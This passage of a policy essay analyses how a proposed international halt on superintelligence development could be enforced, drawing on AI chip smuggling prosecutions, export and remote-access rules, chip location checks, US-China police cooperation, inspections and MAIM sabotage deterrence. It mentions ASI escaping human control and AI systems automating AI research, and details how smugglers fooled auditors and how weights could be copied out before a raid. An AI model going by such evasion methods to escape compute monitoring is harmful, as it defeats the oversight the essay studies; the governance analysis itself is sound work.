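Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarianism but think the current course creates more. They argue that governments could use more advanced AI for mass surveillance, propaganda and police repression, and that a halt would keep such tools from getting better. They also describe the research restrictions as narrow, and hope better monitoring devices on chips will eventually allow fewer inspections. They agree that a ban is usually a poor way to handle a dangerous technology, but make an exception for ASI because they think it is uniquely dangerous.

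This reply is persuasive to readers who share its estimate of the danger. If ASI has even a modest chance of killing everyone, most people would accept some wrongful searches. The reply is less persuasive to readers who expect more ordinary systems. A halt would leave today's models in use, and governments can already use those for surveillance. The police powers would also be certain and immediate, while the repression they are meant to prevent is only predicted.

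The size of the risk depends on which parts of the agreement the police enforce. A rule for large clusters would affect a few hundred companies with lawyers, while a limit of 16 chips and a ban on research would extend to universities, small firms and private homes. Legislators could start with the large clusters, require a warrant for every search of a home, and make the research offences expire unless they voted to renew them. Each of these safeguards would also make it easier for a determined violator to hide.

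## How well have the authorities stopped AI chip smuggling?

The authorities have been much better at solving AI chip smuggling cases than at preventing them. Since 2025, American prosecutors have accused smugglers of sending billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, but they usually brought charges months or years after the chips had left. Researchers estimate that smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips in all.

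### What the chip controls can test

The United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. Enforcement of that rule is the closest existing test of whether police could control the hardware an AI agreement would restrict.

The main difference between the current export controls and an agreement is that China's government does not share the aim of the controls. It says they have only strengthened the Chinese chip industry, and its police have no duty to enforce American export law, so American investigators can do little once a smuggled chip has reached China. Under an agreement, Chinese police would also be looking for smuggled chips, so smuggling should be harder than it is now.

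In some ways, chip smuggling is easier to police than unauthorised AI development would be. A smuggler has to move chips across borders, which produces customs forms, freight bills and bank transfers. A company that trained a forbidden model on chips it already owned would leave none of these records. Most smugglers also want money, so higher costs can put them off.

The US government's aims have also shifted. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, in the same week that the Justice Department announced a case about smuggled H100s and H200s. Juries and foreign governments may take a rule less seriously if the US keeps changing its mind about which chips are dangerous.

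### How investigators build a case

Many cases begin with records that do not match. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Complaint Alleging they Illegally Shipped to China* describes how investigators examined ALX Solutions, a small company near Los Angeles founded shortly after the licence rule took effect. Export records showed at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The supposed recipients had paid nothing, but companies in Hong Kong and China had sent ALX many payments, including one of $1 million.

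Investigators also found that ALX had falsely described a chip shipment in December 2024. They searched its office the following summer and seized two phones, which allegedly contained messages about sending chips to China through Malaysia to evade the law. In August 2025 the police arrested the two people who ran the company.

The messages matter because an export violation is a crime only if it is wilful. A false label could be a clerk's mistake, but a message about evading the controls is hard to explain as an accident. Prosecutors can start with a complaint, in which an investigator swears to the evidence before a judge, but a grand jury must normally approve an indictment before the case goes to trial. Many defendants then plead guilty, and a judge decides the sentence.

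Investigators may also visit the supposed buyer to see whether the chips are there. Officers from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the export controls, carry out these end-use checks abroad with the host government's consent.

Sentences can be far below the 20-year maximum for export violations. In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips illegally, as Clough (2026) reports in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*.

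### Three large cases

In the Operation Gatekeeper investigation, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified the shipping papers, and more than $50 million of the scheme's funding came from China.

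Prosecutors charged two other men separately. They allege that one had workers in American warehouses replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and that the export forms described the chips as ordinary computer parts. The other allegedly told inspectors working for a Hong Kong logistics company not to mention China and, after the authorities detained some of the equipment, discussed what story might get it released. The authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. The court set Hsu's sentencing for February 2026, and he faced up to ten years in prison.

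A much larger case involves a server manufacturer that prosecutors have not named but that is widely believed to be Super Micro Computer in California. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming it would use them itself. A shipping company then allegedly repacked many of them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth in about three weeks in the spring of 2025.

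The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to deceive the manufacturer's auditors. They later prepared some of the dummies for a Commerce Department inspection, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing it. If an AI agreement relied on a register of serial numbers, inspectors would need to do more than read the labels.

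Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors called a "fixer", pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracy to obstruct justice. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that he was accused of lying to a Commerce Department officer during an inspection. The court will sentence him in September 2027, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has not pleaded guilty, and a third defendant has not appeared in court. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says an independent review found that its current senior managers did not know of the scheme.

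In October 2026 the police arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer near Los Angeles, for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. Prosecutors say the Chinese government was a customer. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes an order for 27 servers with H100 chips, priced at about $7.6 million. The packing list showed that they went to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, according to the indictment, an associate of Lui's emailed a Malaysian official to say that all 27 had gone on to China. Lui faces charges of conspiracy, smuggling and money laundering.

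| Case | Period of the alleged exports | Value | First charges or arrests announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | October 2022 to July 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars | August 2025 |
| Operation Gatekeeper | October 2024 to May 2025 | At least $160 million | December 2025 |
| Super Micro servers | 2024 to 2025 | At least $510 million diverted, from $2.5 billion bought | March 2026 |
| Earthmade | 2023 to 2024 | More than $300 million | October 2026 |

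Other defendants allegedly used similar methods. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes three people accused of trying to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian company and send them to China through Thailand. In *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the department announced charges against four people in a Florida case. Taiwanese prosecutors also indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's newer B300 chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

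### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a cloud-computing company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips. American investigators suspect that it helped Chinese companies access technology they could not lawfully buy. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* stresses that nobody has established any wrongdoing, and the authorities have not disclosed any charges.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials jointly inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department later took charge of the criminal investigation. Singapore's police had found no offence by November 2026, but they were still investigating and had warned the former chief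 executive and barred her from returning, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

In a letter, Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings about national security. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the Commerce and Justice Departments published their account of the investigation soon afterwards. The account partly supports her complaint, because the Commerce Department requested records only after the investigation had been open for months, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed about a month after that request.

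### How many chips get through?

Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled. The range is wide because researchers have to infer the trade from court cases, resale offers and sales figures. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024 alone, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

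Epoch AI has since estimated the total smuggled up to the end of 2025 at roughly 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a middle estimate of about 660,000. If that is right, smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls.

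The known seizures are tiny by comparison. Servers like those in the Earthmade order usually hold eight H100s, so the buyer paid about $35,000 per chip. The $50 million seized in Operation Gatekeeper included some cash, but even if all of it had been chips, it would have been only about 1,400 at that price. The authorities would need almost fifty seizures of that size to recover a tenth of the chips in Epoch AI's middle estimate.

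Prosecutors know about more of the trade than they have seized. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* quotes the government's count of 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration. The three large cases above involve about $970 million worth of servers, or about $3 billion if everything in the Super Micro case went to China. At $35,000 per chip, that is equivalent to 28,000 to 84,000 H100s, or roughly 4% to 13% of Epoch AI's middle estimate. These figures are rough because some of the servers held older or newer chips and the allegations may not all be true.

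The controls have still made it harder for China to get chips. Smugglers charge more than Nvidia, cannot easily offer repairs and may not deliver. China would probably have bought far more chips without the controls. But while controls can slow a rival even if many chips get through, one hidden cluster could be enough to make a halt to AI development fail. The chips in Epoch AI's middle estimate would be enough for 660 clusters of 1,000, each of which could take about a month to complete a training run that the MIRI draft forbids.

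### The agency in charge

BIS has a small budget for this work. Congress gave it about $191 million for the 2025 financial year and about $235 million for 2026. It has roughly 600 employees, many of whom process licences or write rules rather than investigate crimes. In 2025 it had one export control officer for the whole of Southeast Asia and Australia, though most of the known smuggling routes run through that region.

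Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, finds the same pattern of shell companies and false paperwork in four federal cases, and points out that the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is a fraction of the money involved. The buyer in the Super Micro case alone spent more than ten times BIS's annual budget on servers. The FBI, customs investigators and the Defense Department's criminal investigators have also worked on chip cases.

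A larger budget would probably help BIS, because investigators can find contradictions in sales and payment records at little cost. An inspector who switches on a few servers at random is also harder to fool than one who reads serial numbers. But more staff would not give BIS access to buildings in China.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that several Southeast Asian countries became leading importers of advanced American chips as the US tightened its controls in the early 2020s. Some of those chips probably went on to China, but many stayed in data centres that appeared to be allowed to serve Chinese customers.

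On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim final rule to restrict this trade, due to take effect three days later. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

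The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it uses. An H100 scores nearly 16,000 with 16-bit numbers, so the limit equals about 750 H100s, as The Vanguard USA reports in *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that share work count together, so a customer could not avoid the limit by splitting one training run across linked sites.

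The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a Malaysian data centre started serving a large Chinese customer next year, its owner would need a licence even though the chips had arrived lawfully. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers are expected to keep records of how data centres check their customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the rule to mean that if a data centre refuses to provide this information, the supplier is presumed to know that the data centre intends a forbidden use.

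Exporters will also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and reports monthly. BIS added this restriction because it thinks chips sent to these countries are unusually likely to end up elsewhere. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

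Courts may not uphold the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS used to advise companies that providing computing power was a service outside the export regulations. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over such services, which suggests that it doubted whether it already had that power. BIS now maintains that its rules have forbidden much of this business since 2023. Prosecutors would struggle to convict anyone for rentals from those years, because defendants could cite the old advice as evidence that they had not wilfully broken the law.

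Even if the rule survives, it would not stop a training run of the size the MIRI draft bans. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s without triggering the new licence requirement, and at 40% of full speed those chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in less than six weeks. The American government chose the limit to keep China from renting very large amounts of computing power. A government that wanted to halt AI development everywhere would need a much lower limit, and would have to apply it to its own companies.

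### Checking where a chip is

Chips could also help to show where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, the delay gives the chip's maximum distance from the server. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, or at most 5 milliseconds each way, it is within 1,500 kilometres and cannot be in mainland China.

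A smuggler can delay a chip's response but not speed it up, so the chip cannot appear nearer than it is. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case could not have responded. The method fails if someone extracts the key from the chip and uses it in another machine. A chip that never connects to the internet would not respond, but the lack of a response could prompt an inspection.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia has built software that lets customers check where their chips are, but its use is optional, so a smuggler would not install it. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location check for exported chips that are subject to the controls, but it would do little about chips that have already been smuggled.

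Chinese officials are suspicious of technology that tracks chips' locations. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had "backdoors" that could let outsiders track them or switch them off. An AI agreement would need location checks that both governments had examined and that neither could use to disable the other's hardware.

Location checks would also miss rented chips, because a chip in Kuala Lumpur that trains a model for a company in Beijing is still where its owner says it is. The November rule and location checks deal with different problems, and a halt to AI development would need both, as well as a way to find out what each chip was computing.

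### When does smuggling pay?

Suppose a smuggler expects to make $20 million, has a 10% chance of being caught, and would pay a $100 million penalty if caught. The expected penalty is $10 million (10% of $100 million). If the smuggler cares only about the average result and would keep the proceeds even if caught, smuggling is still worth $10 million to him.

The government could make the smuggling unprofitable by raising the chance of punishment above 20% or the penalty above $200 million. Congress can raise penalties more easily than BIS can hire and train investigators, but a smuggler who has only $5 million cannot pay $200 million. The law also limits some fines. The maximum for Hsu's company was twice the gross gain from the offence. Under that limit, a gain of $20 million would bring a fine of at most $40 million, so the chance of punishment would have to exceed 50%.

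Many people would not risk ten years in prison for any sum, but criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. A chip smuggler's chance of being caught is unknown. Prosecutors' cases may cover between 4% and 13% of the smuggled chips, as estimated above, but an individual smuggler's risk may be higher or lower than that. Someone who ships chips every month for years takes the risk many times, while an organiser in China, whom American police cannot easily arrest, may face almost no risk.

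### Why punishment may come too late

Punishment would deter an AI developer even less if the developer thought success would put it beyond the authorities' reach. It might hope to move the model to a friendly country, or expect its own government to find the model too valuable to destroy. A developer that believed ASI was close might even expect ASI to make it more powerful than the government that wanted to prosecute it.

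Suppose, again for illustration, that a finished model is worth $500 million to a developer and the penalty is equivalent to $1 billion. The police have a 10% chance of stopping the run before it ends. If they fail, they have an 80% chance of catching the developer later. The total chance of being caught is 82%, so the expected penalty is $820 million. The developer has a 90% chance of finishing the model, so the expected gain is only $450 million, and a rational developer would not start the run.

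Now suppose that the developer expects to escape punishment once the model is finished. Only the 10% chance of being stopped early still counts, so the expected penalty falls to $100 million. The developer would go ahead, no matter how good the police were at solving the crime afterwards. To deter it, the police would need more than a one in three chance of stopping the run in time. If the model were worth $10 billion, they would need more than a 90% chance.

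The authorities were slow to act in the smuggling cases. In the Super Micro case, the Justice Department announced charges about ten months after $510 million worth of servers had allegedly gone to China. In the Earthmade case, the authorities arrested Lui well over a year after the exports had ended. At the Earthmade price, $510 million would buy about 14,500 H100s, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in two days at 40% of full speed.

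An authority can act before a trial. In Operation Gatekeeper, officials detained equipment during the investigation, and Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed without any charge or court ruling. An AI authority could cut off deliveries to a suspicious buyer, seal an unregistered cluster or order a pause before guilt is established. Investigators sometimes prefer to watch a suspect for months to identify everyone involved, as the CIA did with Khan's nuclear network, but they could not safely do this with a cluster that might finish its run that week.

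## What happens when the violator is abroad or is a government?

Police can stop a private developer abroad only if the country that hosts the chips is willing to act. American and Chinese police can work well together on such cases, but both governments have let wider disputes interrupt their cooperation. If the violator is the United States or China itself, it could block inspections on its own territory, leaving the other with intelligence, sanctions and force. Military force delayed nuclear programmes in Iraq and Iran, but it also drove inspectors out, and using it between the United States and China could start a nuclear war.

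### What American and Chinese police can do together

The United States and China signed an agreement on mutual legal assistance in June 2000. It lets prosecutors in one country ask the other to take testimony, hand over bank records, search a building or freeze the proceeds of a crime. Either side can refuse if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, or if helping would harm its security or other essential interests. If the United States asked for help investigating an illegal training run, China could therefore refuse because it had no similar offence, or on grounds of national security even if it did.

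The agreement helps prosecutors get evidence but does not let them extradite suspects. The United States and China have no extradition treaty. American law generally requires a treaty for extradition, and Chinese law forbids extraditing Chinese citizens.

The two governments sometimes return fugitives by other means, such as deportation. According to Xinhua's *China-U.S. law enforcement cooperation yields tangible results* (2026), the United States handed two suspects to China in the first seven months of 2026, and China returned one American wanted for violent crimes. China could send home an American who had run a forbidden project from Shenzhen, but a Chinese citizen who had done so would have to stand trial in China, which does not yet have a law against such projects.

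Officials from both countries also meet in a Joint Liaison Group, which dates from 1998 and covers subjects such as fugitives, drugs and cybercrime. The group does not investigate cases itself. A similar group for AI could agree in advance which office receives a tip and what evidence each country's courts would accept. The incident channel announced in September 2026 does not have this role so far.

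American officials have reason to be careful about what they share with Chinese police. In 2023 a jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over a Chinese campaign to frighten a former official living in New Jersey into returning to China. Before giving Chinese police the name of an AI researcher, American officials would want to know that the investigation concerned a training run and not the researcher's politics.

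### What the fentanyl cases delivered

The best evidence about police cooperation between the US and China comes from fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. Chinese companies make many of the chemicals used to produce it. In 2019 China put legal controls on all fentanyl-type drugs, and a Chinese court sentenced nine traffickers in a case that began with an American tip.

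Political disputes then disrupted cooperation on drugs. In May 2020 the United States put a Chinese police forensic institute on a trade blacklist over the treatment of Uyghurs, and China complained that this harmed work against drugs. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China suspended cooperation on drugs and on legal assistance in criminal matters. The two countries resumed their work on drugs after Biden and Xi met in November 2023, and the United States took the institute off the blacklist that week.

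In early 2025 Trump put a 20% tariff on Chinese goods in two steps because of fentanyl. He halved it after meeting Xi in South Korea that October. The following month China tightened its export controls on 13 fentanyl precursors, the chemicals traffickers use to make the drug, and added three more in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026).

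Police cooperation between the US and China produced substantial results in 2026. In early April the two countries arrested five suspects in simultaneous operations, and American prosecutors publicly thanked China's Ministry of Public Security. *Chinese social media account reveals details of China-US anti-drug cooperation* (Global Times) reports that the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had first presented the case to Chinese officers in Colorado in February. In August, Chinese police acting partly on American information arrested 21 people in Hebei Province and elsewhere. *China, US jointly crack transnational drug trafficking case* (Gokce, 2026) reports that a separate joint investigation begun in 2024 led to an arrest in Tianjin in February 2026.

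| Case | When American information or joint work began | Result in China |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic opioid smuggling | February 2026 | Arrest in early April 2026 |
| Chemicals for synthetic cannabinoids | Early May 2026 | 21 arrests in mid-August 2026 |
| New psychoactive substances | 2024 | Arrest in February 2026 |
| Trafficking of precursors abroad | 2023 | Two convictions in August 2026 |

Most of these accounts come from the Chinese government, which wants credit for helping, but American prosecutors confirmed the April case. The fastest of the four cases took about two months, while a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could finish a training run banned by the MIRI draft in about 29 days. Drug investigators often wait so that they can identify a whole network, but investigators might act faster against a training run if they knew when it would end.

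Global Times reports that a social media account linked to Chinese state television claims officers kept exchanging intelligence and evidence while politics disrupted the formal arrangements. If that is true, an AI agreement should encourage direct contacts between investigators, since these may survive a dispute between presidents. The DEA already has an office in China. But sharing a tip about AI after Beijing had suspended cooperation would be much riskier for an officer than sharing one about drugs.

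### Following a tip to a third country

Suppose the MIRI draft is in force and Malaysia has joined it. A technician tells the American embassy in Kuala Lumpur about 1,000 unregistered H100s in a warehouse in Johor, near Singapore. The cluster belongs to a company in Singapore, and an engineer in Shenzhen runs it remotely. It has been training a model for ten days and needs about 19 more days to finish.

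The draft anticipates this arrangement. Scher and colleagues want each country to be responsible for its own part of a project, so that nobody can escape by putting the company, the staff and the chips in different places. Malaysia would have to halt the run and report it to the coalition's technical body. The following times are guesses, but they show how little slack there would be:

| Step | Time if it goes well | What could delay it |
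|---|---|---|
| American officials check the tip | 3 days | The building's power use looks ordinary |
| They clear the information for sharing | 2 days | It could expose the informant or an intelligence source |
| Malaysian police open a case | 2 days | The law is unclear, or the owner has powerful friends |
| Police obtain a warrant and raid the site | 3 days | The judge wants more evidence, or someone warns the owner |

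The raid would happen on day 20 of the run. If every step took twice as long, it would happen on day 30, after the model was finished.

American officials would do better to pass the tip directly to Malaysian police than to begin with a formal request for legal assistance. A review group appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests for internet records. Prosecutors would still need the formal process later to use Malaysian evidence in an American trial.

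Deciding whether to tell China would be harder. Chinese police could arrest the engineer and secure his copies of the model, but an official in Beijing might warn him. If the Americans left China out, the engineer could copy the weights or delete the logs as soon as he noticed the raid. The best plan would be to act in all three countries at the same time. Police from China, the United States and the United Arab Emirates have worked together before, arresting 276 suspects in a joint operation against online fraud in Dubai, according to Xinhua.

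In Johor, the officers should cut the building's outside network connections before they touch the machines. A model with 700 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 700 gigabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could send all of it abroad in less than ten minutes. Switching off the power would stop the training, but the owner might already have saved a copy elsewhere.

If Malaysia had not joined the agreement, its police might have no AI offence to investigate. They could instead look for false customs papers or stolen electricity, as American prosecutors used tax law against the gangster Al Capone. If the Malaysian government wanted to help, it could probably find a reason to enter the building. If it refused to help, the United States and China would have to treat the case as a dispute with a state, even though the violator was a private company. The same would be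 true if the engineer turned out to work for a Chinese ministry.

### Accusing a government

Under the MIRI draft, a country that suspects another of a violation would first notify that country, the coalition's director-general and its Executive Council. The accused government would have to acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar answer. Scher and colleagues chose a shorter period because AI changes quickly, and they think even five days may be too long.

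If the answer did not settle the matter, the accuser could ask the council for help, including a challenge inspection. The accuser would need credible information, and the council would have to approve the inspection by consensus. The host country would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, other parties could watch the site, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused would have to accept the inspectors, who could report only what was relevant to the agreement.

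The 24-hour deadline is stricter than the Chemical Weapons Convention's, which gives a host up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country. But the whole procedure could still be too slow. If the accuser waited five days for an explanation and the council approved a visit at once, inspectors might enter on the sixth day. A forbidden run on 1,000 H100s would still have weeks left by then, but a run on 10,000 would have finished in about three days. A country with strong evidence should therefore ask for an inspection immediately, which the draft seems to allow.

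Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the council agreed to change the limit. The limit would protect governments from harassment, but it would also make random searches impractical. For example, inspectors would need almost seven years to visit the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified, and mines are only one kind of building that could hide a data centre. Intelligence agencies would have to narrow a long list of suspicious sites to the few worth inspecting.

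Governments may also be reluctant to request inspections of suspected violators. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, although several have accused others of cheating. An accuser risks revealing its sources, and it looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. Routine visits to many sites would be less accusatory.

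### Who would consent to an inspection of itself?

Because both members of the council must agree, China could block a visit to a suspected cluster on its own territory, and the United States could do the same for a site in Nevada. Baruch wanted to abolish this kind of veto for atomic weapons, but the Soviet Union refused.

The other side would still learn something from a refusal. Suppose, for illustration, that the US government thinks there is a 20% chance that a building in China holds an illegal project. A guilty government would refuse an inspection 90% of the time. An innocent one would refuse 30% of the time, because the building might contain military secrets. After a refusal, the chance that the project exists rises to about 43%, which is worrying but hardly enough to justify an attack.

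If an innocent government refused inspection only 5% of the time, a refusal would raise the chance of a violation to about 82%. The inspection rules should therefore make it easy for an innocent government to agree. For instance, inspectors might count chips and measure power without looking at screens, or choose a few rooms at random and leave the others closed.

A government's refusal to allow an inspection can be informative, as North Korea's was in 1993. The IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites after its own samples and American satellite pictures suggested that North Korea had hidden some of its plutonium production. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other governments correctly concluded that it had something to hide, but knowing this did not get the inspectors in.

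Scher and colleagues try to reduce the problem by having the United States and China each verify compliance independently, using its own intelligence agencies. The coalition's technical body would have to give both countries all its information unfiltered, including registers and inspection results. Neither government would need the other's permission to analyse this material or compare it with satellite images. Both would also promise not to hide activities from each other's satellites and other technical means of monitoring, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their arms treaties.

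The promise would be harder to keep for AI than for missiles. The draft lists "cyber" among the technical means and forbids countries to interfere with lawful monitoring. Read literally, this could mean that China must not block some American attempts to look inside Chinese computers, and vice versa. Neither country's security services would welcome that. A hacker who enters a data centre to count its chips can usually also steal the model or sabotage the training run, and the owner cannot easily tell which the hacker intends.

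Independent verification could confirm a government's suspicions, but it would not settle a dispute. China could call American evidence fabricated, the United States might refuse to publish it in order to protect its sources, and no court would have the authority to decide between them.

### Sanctions and "Protective Actions"

If the Executive Council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, require the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger measures. These decisions also appear to need consensus, so the council could do little against its own members. Each country could still act alone. Under Article XII of the draft, governments should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in an emergency.

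Sanctions have a mixed record. They helped bring Iran to the 2015 agreement that limited its nuclear programme, but UN sanctions since 2006 have not made North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. Sanctions between the United States and China would also hurt the country that imposed them. When American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145% in April 2025, China had already restricted exports of rare-earth metals, which carmakers and arms companies need. The two governments reduced their tariffs about five weeks later. A government that thought ASI was within reach would probably accept a much longer trade war.

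The next step in the draft is "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks on AI projects, chip seizures, and military strikes on AI hardware. MIRI has discussed such measures for years. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) cites a 2023 argument in Time magazine by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

A country could take Protective Actions if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build ASI in breach of the agreement, or was about to. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate. The attacker would have to limit harm to civilians where it could, publish its reasons as soon as security allowed, say what would make it stop, and stop once the threat had ended. It could not use the action to seize territory or overthrow a government. Countries outside the agreement, including those that had withdrawn,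 could also be targets.

Scher and colleagues argue that spelling these rules out is safer than leaving them implicit, because governments would know what to expect and a state that overreacted would have broken a written standard. The other parties would promise not to retaliate against an action that met the requirements.

The weakness is that each government would judge its own case. The Executive Council would review an action only after it happened. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, it could apparently block a finding that it had acted wrongly, and China could block a finding that it had acted properly. China would also have a strong incentive to say that the attack failed the necessity test and that its own promise not to retaliate did not apply.

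Under the draft, the United States could therefore decide alone that the agreement allowed it to destroy a suspicious building, even though China could block the council from sending a few inspectors there. Making inspections easier to approve would reduce the temptation to use force.

### Threatening sabotage without an agreement

Some strategists would rely on threats without waiting for a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. They expect a great power to sabotage a rival's AI project if it believes the project could give the rival total dominance or escape everyone's control. If both sides expect sabotage, neither has much reason to start such a project.

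The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, however, a state threatens to wreck a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The attacks could start with covert sabotage and escalate to open cyberattacks, then missiles, which would give the rival several chances to back down.

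The main red line in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems design better AI systems without human help. MIRI objects that this line comes very late, possibly too late for anyone to respond. A company could also approach it gradually, giving its AI systems a little more of the research each month, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Foreign governments would find it hard to see what was happening inside the company. They could threaten sabotage to get inspections, but until inspections began they would not know when to carry out the threat.

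AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a government could miss a real breakthrough, or attack because it mistook ordinary work for a threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce ASI, which would leave time to act. They also think red lines can be useful without being exact. The United States has not told other countries precisely how large a cyberattack on its power grid would bring a military response, yet none has brought the grid down. Talks between the two governments, and small acts of sabotage if talks failed, could make the lines clearer.

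Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a project, because developers could restore a copy of the model saved before the attack. MIRI reports that in two war games, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the work but did not end it. War games are weak evidence, but real sabotage could have the same result.

Hendrycks and Khoja quote Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, as arguing that a country would lose about as much by halting its own programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well keep going and hope that the attack failed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a country determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow its research.

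But protecting AI projects from sabotage could make the situation more dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* advises countries against making their projects too hard to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, points out that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should oppose the very highest level of cybersecurity at AI companies. However, weak security would also let criminals and spies steal the models.

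Delaney has estimated how likely MAIM would be to work if the United States led the race. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American ASI to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down to avoid a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The hree figures are his own judgments, and he treats them as largely independent, but at those odds even a sympathetic analyst would probably not rely on MAIM alone.

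The MIRI draft addresses part of MIRI's own criticism, because an unregistered cluster is a much earlier and clearer warning than automated research. The draft also gives the suspected government a chance to explain. But its last resort is still sabotage or a strike, so the doubts about whether these would work still apply.

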